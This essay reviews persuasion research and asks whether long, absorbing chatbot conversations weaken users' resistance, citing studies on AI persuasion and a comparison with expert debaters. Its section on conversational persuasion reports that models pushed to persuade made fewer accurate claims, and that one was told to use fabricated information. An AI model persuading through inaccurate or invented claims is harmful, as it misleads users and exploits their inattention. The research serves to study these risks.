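# Do long, absorbing conversations with AI systems weaken resistance to persuasion?

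## What resistance to persuasion is and how it is measured

Resistance to persuasion means holding or defending an attitude against an attempt to change it. People resist by arguing back, discounting the speaker, or avoiding the message. Much of what psychologists know about it comes from studies of speeches, advertisements and printed texts that took a few minutes to hear or read. A conversation with an AI chatbot, by contrast, can run for hours, and some people return to the same chatbot or AI companion for months.

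Suppose a woman has spent two hours with a chatbot planning a move to another city. When they discuss living without a car, the chatbot says that car traffic has fallen by half in cities with free buses. The figure is doubtful, and in the first minute she might well have asked which cities. Would she still ask now? One view is that she would not, because an absorbing conversation makes her less wary. Another is that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information, and two hours of conversation matter only because they contain more of it. A third is that everyday use changes most opinions very little. Choosing between these views requires distinguishing changing one's mind because of a good argument from failing to notice a bad one, though the two look alike from outside.

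### Attitudes, persuasion and resistance

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines attitudes as general evaluations of oneself, other people, objects and issues, and persuasion as any change in those evaluations that results from exposure to a communication. Under this definition, a sound statistic and a charming voice both persuade if they change someone's attitude. In research on AI, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons a person consciously evaluates, from manipulation, which often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits weaknesses in how people judge.

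Briñol, Tormala and colleagues find that the literature uses "resistance" in four ways: for the outcome of showing little or no change, a process such as arguing back, the goal of staying unpersuaded, and a lasting quality of an attitude or a person. The outcome alone is weak evidence that someone defended their attitude. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) point out in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* that a message can also fail because it was badly designed.

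The best-studied resistance process is counterarguing, which means producing objections to a message, silently or aloud, while receiving it. The woman planning her move could also doubt the chatbot as a source, or recognise a sales technique. Recognising one draws on what psychologists call persuasion knowledge, the awareness that someone is trying to persuade and by what means. She could also ignore the bus figure and rehearse her own reasons for keeping a car. Valli and Nai (2022), in *Let Me Think about It*, distinguish eight strategies and criticise research for often reducing resistance to counterarguing alone.

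Scrutiny is different from resistance. It means thinking about the merits of a claim, and it can end in agreement, as when someone checks the bus figure and finds it sound. People can also resist without much scrutiny, for example by rejecting every argument for free buses, good or bad.

### Thoughts about a message, and two routes to persuasion

In 1968 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald proposed what became the cognitive response model. He argued that people change their minds more because of their own thoughts about a message than because of its content. If the bus figure makes the woman think of a city where the streets did get quieter, she becomes more inclined to believe the claim. If she wonders who did the counting, her view stays the same or she becomes less inclined to believe it. Anything that prevents doubts like this should therefore make a weak claim more persuasive.

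*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) offers some support. Students read an interview in which a university administrator argued for a change, such as a switch to a trimester system. Among students who expected to discuss the topic later, favourable thoughts about the message went with more opinion change (a correlation of .41) and unfavourable thoughts with less (−.32). The correlations were weaker among students who expected to discuss something else (.20 and −.16). However, the students listed their thoughts after marking their opinions, so some of those thoughts may have been justifications after the fact.

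The difference between her two groups illustrates Petty and Cacioppo's wider theory of two routes to persuasion. A person on the central route weighs the arguments, while a person on the peripheral route relies instead on cues such as the speaker's confidence, expertise or likeability. The routes are the ends of a continuum, and where someone falls on it depends on motivation (whether the issue matters to them) and ability (whether they have the knowledge and free attention to weigh the arguments). Distraction reduces ability, which is why experiments published in 1976 used it to disrupt counterarguing. Chaiken draws a similar distinction between systematic processing and heuristic processing, in which people apply rules of thumb such as agreeing with people they like.

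The same feature of a message can persuade by either route. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to buy. A smoker worried about tar may read and judge the reasons, while a teenage non-smoker may come to like the brand simply because the list is long. A chatbot that produces fact after fact could also persuade by either route, so counting its facts cannot show that anyone weighed them.

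The theory also predicts that attitudes formed by weighing arguments last longer. Chaiken telephoned her students about ten days later. Among those who had read a likeable administrator and had not expected to discuss the topic, the initial shift of 2.59 points on a 15-point scale had fallen to 1.65. Among those who had read the same administrator but expected a discussion, the shift went from 2.48 to 2.78, which is no real change.

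### Four ways of measuring resistance

The basic measure is attitude before and after a conversation, set against a control group. The control group matters because opinions drift anyway, and because answering a question once can alter the answer the second time. In the experiments behind *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people in Britain rated their agreement with political statements before and after a chat, and the researchers took the persuasive effect to be

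effect = average opinion afterwards in the persuaded group − average opinion afterwards in the control group.

A small effect means resistance only in the sense of an outcome. The number gives no clue to what went on in people's heads.

Thought listing is meant to supply that. Chaiken gave her students three minutes to write down their thoughts about what the administrator had said. Two raters then sorted each statement by whether it concerned the message or the administrator, and whether it was positive, negative or neutral. They classified "Reason for trimester not sound logically" as a negative thought about the message, in other words a counterargument. The raters' counts agreed well, with correlations mostly above .8.

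Asking people what they thought can fail as a measure if the question comes too late. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983) asked 160 students what had crossed their minds during a razor advertisement, but only after they had looked through all twelve advertisements in a booklet. The students listed an average of 1.18 thoughts about the product, and the number did not vary with anything the experimenters had changed. Asking chatbot users after two hours what they thought in the ninetieth minute risks the same problem, and interrupting them to ask would break the absorption under study.

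A simpler method is to ask people directly how much they argued back. *Measuring Counterargument*, a review of the common techniques, covers closed-ended questions like this and checklists on which people tick the thoughts they recognise. Such answers depend on people noticing and remembering their own objections. Open questions have a related weakness, because people may be wrong about what did or didn't persuade them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations about conspiracy beliefs, participants explained why the AI had or had not persuaded them, and the language model GPT-4o coded their answers for six kinds of praise and nine kinds of criticism.

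Researchers can also measure resistance by coding what users say to a chatbot, which is easy because the conversation is already in writing. Smith and colleagues sorted 1,927 user turns into 16 strategies for responding and pushing back. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations, a language model instead coded what the AI did, such as whether it dodged a user's argument by changing the subject. The researchers checked the coding by hand on 57 of 452 transcripts, and a second human coder agreed with the model about 90% of the time. This coding describes the persuader's conduct but doesn't measure the user's resistance. Even a full coding of user turns misses objections that people think of but do not type.

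### The argument-quality gap

None of these measures separates a person who accepts a good argument from one who would have accepted anything. For that, researchers vary the arguments. They give some people strong arguments for a position and others weak arguments for the same position, then compare the shifts:

argument-quality gap = shift caused by strong arguments − shift caused by weak arguments.

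The reasoning is that scrutiny makes the merits of a good argument and the flaws of a bad one easier to see. People who scrutinize an argument should therefore shift their views considerably toward a strong one, but only slightly toward a weak one, or even away from it. People who don't scrutinize arguments should respond to strong and weak ones in the same way.

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) describes a classic experiment with 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recording that argued for a compulsory final examination. The strong version cited evidence, such as a recovery in test scores at other universities that had adopted the exam. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, including one about the author's friend, who had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious post. Half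 of the students believed the exam might start the next year, and the other half believed it was ten years away. The experimenters also attributed the argument to either an expert commission or a high-school class.

When the commission was the source and the exam was a year away, agreement was 0.64 among students who heard strong arguments and −0.38 among those who heard weak ones, a gap of 1.02. These scores are in units of the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread, explained below). When the exam was ten years away, the same commission produced scores of 0.40 and 0.25, a gap of 0.15. Students who heard no message scored −0.18, so the weak arguments seem to have somewhat persuaded students with nothing at stake, although the difference from the no-message group was not statistically reliable. Memory does not explain the pattern, because personal stakes had no effect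 on how many arguments students could recall, and recall was almost unrelated to agreement.

In a hypothetical experiment, two groups discuss free buses with a chatbot and rate their support from 0 to 100. One group gets the arguments in the first few minutes, and the other gets them after two hours of talk about other things. Half of each group gets strong arguments and the other half gets weak ones. Shifts in support are measured relative to a control group that never discussed buses.

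| Group | Shift, strong arguments | Shift, weak arguments | Average shift | Argument-quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minutes | +16 | +4 | +10 | 12 |
| After two hours | +11 | +9 | +10 | 2 |

After two hours of conversation, the second group has nearly stopped telling good arguments from bad. It has become less open to good arguments and more open to bad ones, and these changes cancel out in the average, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the conversation made no difference.

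The gap needs to be read alongside the average shift, because a group that dismisses everything also has a gap near zero. Comparing gaps also takes more people. With equal numbers in all four cells, the difference between two gaps has twice the standard error of the difference between two average shifts, so the same precision requires four times as many people. Chaiken's experiment had a version of this problem. As she had predicted, likeability swayed the students with little at stake and the number of arguments swayed the others, but the direct tests of whether the two groups differed were not statistically significant.

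A more basic limit is how researchers define "strong" and "weak" arguments. Areni objects in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion* that they usually rely on pretest results or their own ad hoc judgment, without a theory of what makes an argument good. In the examination study, strong arguments were those that had drawn mostly favourable thoughts from earlier students. They did not have to be true, and Petty and Cacioppo mention that experimenters may fabricate information to build them. A wide gap between the effects of strong and weak arguments therefore indicates that people are thinking about the arguments, but not that they would notice a made-up statistic.

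### Long conversations and absorbing ones

"Long" can mean many turns, many minutes or many weeks. The conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* averaged seven turns and nine minutes, much shorter than the woman's two hours. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, followed people who were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, but the issue under study came up in only a few of those. Each kind of length could affect resistance differently. More turns give the user more chances to object and the chatbot more chances to answer. More minutes bring more content but also fatigue. Over weeks, familiarity and trust can grow even if each conversation is short.

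Immersion is separate from all three. It means absorbed attention to a conversation or story that leaves less attention for anything else. Someone can become absorbed in a story within five minutes, or stay bored through two hours of tax questions. Fatigue and hard material can also use up attention without absorbing anyone. They do this by adding to cognitive load, the demand that a task places on limited working memory and attention. An experiment that only compares short chats with long ones cannot separate these causes.

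Weaker counterarguing also doesn't prove that immersion is the cause. Fransen and colleagues report that people argue back less against stories, and they suggest this is because a story's persuasive purpose is harder to see. Revealing the purpose or warning people in advance can restore counterarguing. If the woman doesn't challenge the bus figure, she may have no attention to spare, or she may not have noticed that anyone was trying to persuade her.

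### Reading the size of an effect

Studies of chatbots report their results in different units. Some divide the shift in people's answers by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. This allows comparison between studies that used different scales. Others report percentage points, the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 40% to 50% is ten percentage points but a 25% increase.

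Velez and colleagues found that a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against people's views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. This equals 0.49 points on the five-point scale, or about half the distance between two neighbouring answers. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person after such a conversation agrees with the chatbot's side more than about 64% of the control group does. The researchers also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote, counting neutral answers as no. By this measure, the conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points.

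The last figure sounds by far the largest, partly because many people can be close to the line between yes and no, where a small change in attitude changes their vote. It also differs from the percentage points in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which measure movement along a scale of agreement. A ten-point shift there could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that a tenth of the people moved the whole length of the scale while the rest stayed where they were. Effects in standard deviations also depend on how much a group disagrees to begin with. Five points on a 100-point scale is 0.2 standard deviations if answers typically lie 25 points from the average, and 0.5 if they typically lie 10 points away.

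## The case that absorption lowers the guard

Objecting to a claim takes work. When the woman planning her move reads that car traffic fell by half in cities with free buses, she has to compare that figure with what she already believes about traffic, notice that the two don't fit, and ask why. Fransen and colleagues similarly describe counterarguing as starting when people compare new information with their existing beliefs and notice a discrepancy. Making the comparison takes attention and some motive, such as a suspicion that the figure is wrong.

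The first view holds that an absorbing conversation leaves people less able and less motivated to question a claim. Suppose a woman has spent two hours planning a move with a chatbot when it cites a statistic about buses. She is thinking about rents, school places and moving dates, and has little attention left for the figure. She also has less desire to challenge it, because the chatbot has been useful all evening, she is enjoying the planning, and disputing one number would interrupt it, so she doesn't question it.

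People can let a claim pass without believing it, so the argument also needs the premise that people tend to believe claims unless they reject them. If people instead left unexamined claims undecided, an absorbed user would not come to believe them. Psychologists have tested each step of this argument, mostly decades before chatbots existed, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

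### Distraction while listening

Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby published the founding experiment in 1964. *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (Stiff and Mongeau, 2016) describes how some college students watched a film of a professor denouncing fraternities, while others heard the same speech as they watched *Day of the Painter*, an amusing and unrelated short film. Festinger and Maccoby expected the comedy to keep students from thinking up replies to the professor, and the students who watched it did change their views more.

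In 1970 Robert Osterhouse and Timothy Brock used flashing lights to distract people who were listening to a message they disagreed with. Distracted listeners produced fewer counterarguments and moved further toward the speaker's position, as the first view would predict.

A rival explanation was that people who have to work hard to follow a speech might justify the effort by deciding that the speech was worth it. If so, distraction should increase agreement whatever the quality of the arguments. If distraction instead works by disrupting thought, its effect should depend on what the listener would otherwise have been thinking.

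Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock tested these two accounts against each other in 1976, in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*. Students listened to a recorded message that called for higher tuition at their university. The arguments were easy to refute in one version and hard to refute in the other. As they listened, the students also had to record where on a screen an X appeared. There were four levels of distraction, from no Xs to one every few seconds. Afterwards the students gave their opinions and listed their thoughts.

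As the Xs came faster, students agreed more with the weak message, which was easy to refute, and less with the strong one, which was hard to refute. Distraction also reduced their objections to the weak message and their favourable thoughts about the strong one. Effort justification cannot explain why agreement with the strong message fell.

Distraction weakened the students' thinking about the merits of the message. It therefore made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less persuasive, as two hours of conversation did in the hypothetical bus experiment. An absorbing evening could likewise make the woman more likely to accept a bad argument and less likely to learn from a good one.

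The first view therefore cannot claim that absorbed people agree with whatever they hear. Absorption should make a chatbot with poor arguments more persuasive and one with good arguments less so. If people agreed less with a chatbot late in a long conversation, their guard could still have dropped, provided that the chatbot's arguments were sound.

### Lost objections or lost comprehension

Poor comprehension could also explain the crossover. Listeners who barely take in an argument have no reason to be put off by a weak one or won over by a strong one, so the gap between the two could narrow without any effect on counterarguing.

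In 1986 Buller combined 38 studies of distraction in a meta-analysis. Distractions unrelated to the speaker, such as flashing lights, generally reduced attitude change, apparently by making the message harder to understand. Buller found little support for the idea that distraction persuades by blocking counterarguments. According to Stiff and Mongeau, distraction was consistently linked more strongly to poorer comprehension than to fewer counterarguments. Buller warned, though, that the measures of counterarguing may have been too questionable to test the idea fairly, and called the overall effect of unrelated distractions moderate at best.

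This is evidence against the view that distraction makes people agree, but it counts less against the claim that distraction weakens scrutiny. An average over many experiments combines strong messages with weak ones. Given the crossover, distraction should reduce persuasion on average if most of the messages were reasonably good. The strength of the distraction may also matter. Stiff and Mongeau note that small distractions are unlikely to harm comprehension enough to make a message less persuasive. A mild distraction might therefore keep a listener from thinking of some objections while leaving the message intelligible, and absorption in a pleasant conversation is probably closer to this than to tracking Xs every few seconds.

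Buller separately treated distraction by the speaker's own behaviour, such as intense language or unusual gestures, which draws attention away from the message and towards the speaker. This distraction was associated with slightly more attitude change when the source was credible (an average correlation of .15) and slightly less when the source had low credibility (−.10). Its correlation with counterarguing was .00. If a chatbot's voice or personality absorbs someone, these results suggest that its influence will depend on how much the person trusts it, and that the person need not raise fewer objections to be persuaded.

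Albarracin and Wyer (2001), in *Elaborative and Nonelaborative Processing of a Behavior-Related Communication*, looked more closely at what distraction disrupts. They gave 83 students five minutes to read a newsletter that supported comprehensive examinations with either strong or weak arguments. All the students heard quiet coffee-shop noise, and half also heard a loud conversation while they read, in which a male student tried to get to know a female student. The students then rated their attitude toward voting for the exams on a scale from −5 to +5.

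The argument-quality gap was 2.61 points without the loud conversation and 0.62 with it. Yet the distracted students had evidently understood the newsletter. When asked to rate the likelihood of each promised consequence from 0 to 10, they rated those in the strong version 2.10 points higher than those in the weak version, compared with a difference of 2.08 for undistracted students. The distracted students could tell plausible claims from implausible ones just as well, but their overall attitude hardly reflected it.

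Albarracin and Wyer conclude that distracted readers judge the separate claims in a message but fail to combine those judgments into an attitude. They report no sign that distraction kept people from refuting the message's arguments, and poor comprehension doesn't explain the effect of distraction either. By analogy, if someone asked the woman about the bus figure, she might say it sounded doubtful and still come away more in favor of free buses. A survey that measured only whether she believed the figure would miss the change in her attitude.

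The newsletter's arguments also affected how students evaluated consequences it had left out, such as extra work, but less so when the students were distracted. Albarracin and Wyer tentatively infer that people first assess what a message mentions and only then consider what it omits. For the woman, the omission might be that those cities also raised their parking charges. She would have to think of that herself, and when her attention is limited, such thoughts may be the first she loses.

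### When there is no guard to lower

Distraction can only suppress objections that people would otherwise have had. Tetlock, in *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change* (1976), examined attacks on cultural truisms, which are beliefs so widely shared that people rarely have to defend them. The usual example is that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He compared no distraction with two levels of distraction and found no effect on comprehension, belief, attitude or counterarguing. In a second experiment, neither one hour nor 23 hours of sensory deprivation had an effect. The two experiments had only a hundred participants in total, so small effects could have gone undetected.

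Tetlock read the result as broadly consistent with the theory that distraction disrupts counterarguing, since people who have never defended a belief have few counterarguments to disrupt. This explanation fits less well for participants who had first received a message supplying counterarguments, because they did argue back more. If the theory is right, distraction should have disrupted their objections, but Tetlock reports no effect of distraction on any measure. He called for a further test on a topic that was not a truism.

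More recent studies of people who use several media at once have mixed results. *Media Multitasking Effects on Cognitive vs. Attitudinal Outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies, found that multitasking harmed cognitive outcomes but had positive effects on persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis into Multiscreening and Advertising Effectiveness* (2019), which covers only the use of several screens at once, found no direct or total effect on emotional responses to advertising. A second screen could plausibly weaken an advertisement's effect by making viewers less likely to take it in, or strengthen it by making them less likely to argue with it. Which effect is stronger would vary with the advertisement, and neither meta-analysis's average can show whether viewers had become worse at telling good arguments from bad.

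### Belief under load

The premise that people believe claims they don't examine comes from an old dispute in philosophy. Descartes held that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it. Spinoza held that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it, and that rejecting it is a separate, later step. If Spinoza was right, people who are interrupted before they can reject a false statement should go on believing it.

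Daniel Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone tested this in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, published in 1990. Participants read definitions of supposed Hopi words, such as "A monishna is a star", and after each one learned whether it was true or false. On some trials, a tone sounded immediately afterwards and they had to press a button. Participants later remembered about a third of the false definitions as true when they had been interrupted, and about a fifth when they had not. Interruption did not make them remember true definitions as false, an asymmetry that Spinoza's account predicts.

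In a 1993 experiment by Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone, participants read reports of two robberies as the text crawled across a screen, and knew that the statements in red were false. The false statements made a robbery sound worse for some readers and milder for others. Half of the participants also had to watch for a particular digit among numbers moving across the same screen. Participants with this extra task recommended about eleven years in prison when the false statements made the crime sound worse and about six when they made it sound milder. Those without it recommended about seven years and six years, respectively.

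Participants in both experiments only had to remember which statements were false, because the experimenters had told them. Chatbot users don't have that help. The woman would have to work out for herself that the bus figure was wrong, which is harder, so load might hurt her more.

Later experiments narrowed the finding considerably. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov reported in 2005 that load did not push people toward belief when a statement's falsity was informative in itself. Learning that a man does *not* own a television, for instance, tells you something about him. In 2009 Tobias Richter, Sascha Schroeder and Britta Wöhrmann found that people could reject false statements efficiently, even under load, when the statements contradicted things they knew well, whereas participants given the invented Hopi definitions had no knowledge to check them against.

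In a 2018 study, Myrto Pantazi, Mikhail Kissine and Olivier Klein also used crime reports with statements marked as false. They found that the false statements influenced people's judgments and memories even when nothing distracted them. If people are this prone to treat false information as true when paying full attention, absorption explains less of why they believe it.

These results suggest that load matters most for people with moderate knowledge of a subject, who could question a claim but only by stopping to think. Someone who knows the facts well can reject a false claim with little effort, and someone who knows nothing about the subject has no objections for load to suppress. The woman falls between the two on the bus figure. She has no traffic data, but she knows enough to wonder where the number came from.

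### Absorption in stories

Distraction is an imperfect model of absorption. Tracking Xs pulled the students' attention away from the message, whereas a person absorbed in a conversation attends closely to it. Research on stories is a closer match in this respect.

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock called this state transportation, and in 2000 they published a questionnaire for measuring it, along with four experiments. Their main text was *Murder at the Mall*, in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping centre. Readers who reported more transportation agreed more with beliefs that the story implied, for example that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. They also circled less of the text when asked to mark anything that seemed false. It made little difference whether the experimenters presented the story as fact or as fiction.

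The circling task comes close to the evidence the first view requires, because it suggests that absorbed readers notice fewer flaws. But most of the evidence compares readers who happened to be more or less absorbed. The causation could be reversed, since a passage that seems false may break a reader's absorption. A reader who already thinks psychiatric patients are dangerous may also find the story more gripping.

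*Overcoming Resistance Through Narratives*, a 2020 meta-analysis by Chelsea Ratcliff and Ye Sun, found that stories met with somewhat less resistance, including counterarguing, than other messages did, and that people who were more engaged in a story resisted it less. The comparison between stories and other messages comes from experiments, so it is better evidence of cause than the link with engagement. But it cannot show that absorption lowered resistance, because a story's hidden persuasive purpose could have the same effect.

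Absorbing fiction doesn't always persuade, either. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* tested whether conspiracist fiction made viewers more inclined to believe in conspiracy theories, and found that it did not. The study also measured counterarguing, partly by asking viewers whether they had thought that "the theory advocated by the characters was ludicrous".

A chat about moving house has no plot or characters, so the results on stories carry over best to role-play and to companions with an invented life. In other conversations, absorption may lower resistance mainly to claims that are incidental to what absorbs the person. If the woman is absorbed in the question of whether she can manage without a car, she may examine the bus figure more closely because it bears directly on that question. If she is absorbed in comparing flats and the figure comes up in passing, her attention is elsewhere,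 much as it was for the students watching the comedy.

### Mental fatigue

Long conversations might also wear people down, and a theory that was popular among psychologists for years could explain how. Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998 that all acts of self-control draw on one limited resource, and they called the state of having used it up ego depletion. In their best-known experiment, hungry students who had to resist chocolate and eat radishes gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those allowed the chocolate kept going for about 19.

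Christian Wheeler, Pablo Briñol and Anthony Hermann applied the idea to persuasion in 2007, reasoning that arguing against a message also takes self-control. Participants first did a task that either required self-control or didn't, then read a message they were inclined to oppose. The demanding task made weak arguments more persuasive, seemingly because people argued back less. On this theory, the woman would argue back less simply because she had spent the evening making decisions.

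The theory then did badly in replication. A 2010 meta-analysis had found an average depletion effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same agreed procedure with 2,141 participants and found an effect of 0.04. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues found an effect of 0.06 across 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants, using procedures chosen with the help of experts on the theory. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. The earlier average was probably inflated because journals were more willing to publish positive results.

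None of these large replications measured persuasion, so they did not test the 2007 finding directly, but they remove most of the reason to expect it to hold. Their tasks lasted only minutes, so they also do not show that people stay sharp through a long evening. Ordinary tiredness and lack of sleep can impair attention whether or not self-control draws on a special resource. But the claim that two hours with a chatbot lowers a user's resistance by tiring them needs evidence from long conversations, because the depletion experiments no longer support it.

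### From a recording to a chat

Most of the classic messages were recordings that played at a set speed, so a listener who stopped to think about one argument missed the next. Even Gilbert's crime reports moved across the screen at a fixed pace. In a typed chat, the user controls the pace and can stop, scroll back, look something up, or ask the chatbot where a figure comes from.

There is good reason to think that control over the medium helps people process a message. Stiff and Mongeau describe a 1976 experiment in which Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly presented easy and difficult messages in writing, on audio and on video. People understood the difficult message best in writing, which Stiff and Mongeau attribute to the chance to reread. *Media Multitasking Effects on Cognitive vs. Attitudinal Outcomes* found that multitasking harmed cognitive outcomes more when people had less control over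 the medium.

Albarracin and Wyer came closest to testing the role of time. They repeated their newsletter experiment with 164 students and ten minutes of reading instead of five. Beforehand, they put the students in a happy or angry mood by having them write about a personal experience and giving them either Coke or bitter tonic water. The effect of mood in the table is the attitude of the happy students minus that of the angry students, on the same scale from −5 to +5.

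| Reading time | Distraction | Argument-quality gap | Effect of mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Low | 2.61 | −0.73 |
| 5 minutes | High | 0.62 | 1.79 |
| 10 minutes | Low | 1.05 | −0.28 |
| 10 minutes | High | 1.10 | 1.16 |

When readers had ten minutes, distraction no longer narrowed the gap. Albarracin and Wyer conclude that the extra time let distracted readers finish the thinking that the noise had interrupted. If the same holds for chats, users who can pause can counter distraction in a way that the audiences of the 1960s and 1970s could not.

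The figures only partly fit that conclusion. Most of the change in the pattern came from undistracted readers, among whom the gap shrank from 2.61 to 1.05. Among distracted readers, it rose by only about half a point. The gap may have shrunk because undistracted readers used the extra minutes to think of their own objections, even to the strong newsletter. Albarracin and Wyer did find that these readers relied more on what they already knew and less on what the newsletter claimed. The two reading times also come from separate experiments, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

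The experimenters also imposed the ten-minute pause, whereas nobody imposes one on a chatbot user. An absorbed user may be the least likely to pause, because people stop to check when they have doubts, and absorption is supposed to prevent doubt. Spoken conversations with chatbots also lose part of the advantage of text, although the user can still interrupt. The chance to reply could strengthen or weaken resistance. Writing an answer may prompt the woman to ask which cities the chatbot means, or it may occupy her with the next question about flats.

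Her stakes help her. People who spend two hours talking about their own move, health or money have a strong motive to get the answer right, at least on the points they see as important, as did the students who thought they might soon have to sit the compulsory exam. The motive is weaker for a passing remark about national transport policy.

Mood could be harder to guard against than lack of time. Among distracted students, those in a good mood favoured the exams more than those in a bad mood, by 1.79 points when they had five minutes and by 1.16 when they had ten. Even with more time, they treated a feeling that came from a letter and a soft drink as a feeling about the exams. A chatbot user who has spent a pleasant evening could make the same mistake about free buses, even after taking time to reread the argument.

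## The case that conversation persuades by informing

The second view holds that chatbots persuade mainly by quickly supplying many relevant facts on whatever subject comes up. If it is right, a longer conversation persuades more only because it contains more information, and the woman planning her move could have come to support free buses in the first minute, given enough good reasons.

*Just the Facts* explains how information could change conspiracy beliefs. People who think the moon landing was faked usually have specific reasons, such as that the flag seems to wave without wind. A sceptical friend may not know why it looks that way, but a chatbot can immediately reply that a rod along the top edge held the flag out. On this account, the friend could persuade just as well with the same reply, and such beliefs survive partly because believers rarely hear the relevant evidence.

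If conversation persuades by informing, removing the facts should remove most of the effect, while removing the friendliness, or even the conversation, should matter little as long as the facts remain. Hours of talk about flats and moving dates should not increase support for free buses. That would fit the finding by Velez and colleagues that one open argument moved attitudes far more than eight weeks of stealth persuasion.

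### Counting claims

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 participants and 19 language models. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. GPT-4o's message shifted opinion by 6.1 percentage points, and its conversations shifted opinion by 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the message shifted opinion by 6.9 points, and conversations by 3.6 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

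Conversation could persuade more than a message for many reasons, so the researchers also varied how the models argued. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible produced a shift of 8.3 points. An instruction to focus on facts and evidence produced 10.6 points, the most of any strategy. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and swapping personal experiences. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

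The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. These are correlations, because the experimenters randomised the instructions and the models but not the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence may also change how relevant the argument is or how confident it sounds.

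*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also reports that the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training that rewarded open-source models for persuasive replies raised their persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

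False claims might therefore explain the persuasion, since an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A better reason to doubt the idea is that conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, which suggests that inaccuracy may be a by-product of making many claims.

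The advantage of the fact-based instruction has not held up in every study. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reused the instruction word for word with 12,988 participants. On university fees for illegal immigrants, it raised the share of people on the chatbot's side by 19.6 percentage points, against 21.0 for a plain instruction to persuade. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3. Compared with the plain instruction, it increased the effects of Claude, Gemini and Grok by less than two points each and reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

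Newer models may fill their messages with facts without being asked. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers using a persuasion prompt from the earlier experiments counted 2.01 checkable claims per message, about 2.9 times the earlier average of 0.70. They think the most likely reason is that they used a newer model, although they did not compare models directly. This could explain why the instruction added so little for three of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, but not why GPT-4.1 got worse.

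### Debaters against a chatbot

If facts are what persuade people, the persuader who can deliver the most facts in the time available should have the advantage. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information throughput, the amount of content a persuader delivers per unit of time, explains why chatbots are more persuasive than skilled people.

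Fifty-six debaters took part, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the British policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They and several AI models then argued by text with members of the public, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Across the experiments on political attitudes, these conversations had a median of six turns and 14 minutes. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

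Forty-three debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. In the same experiment, the researchers made some of the AI models write messages as short as a debater's and send them as slowly.

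| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters tied. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

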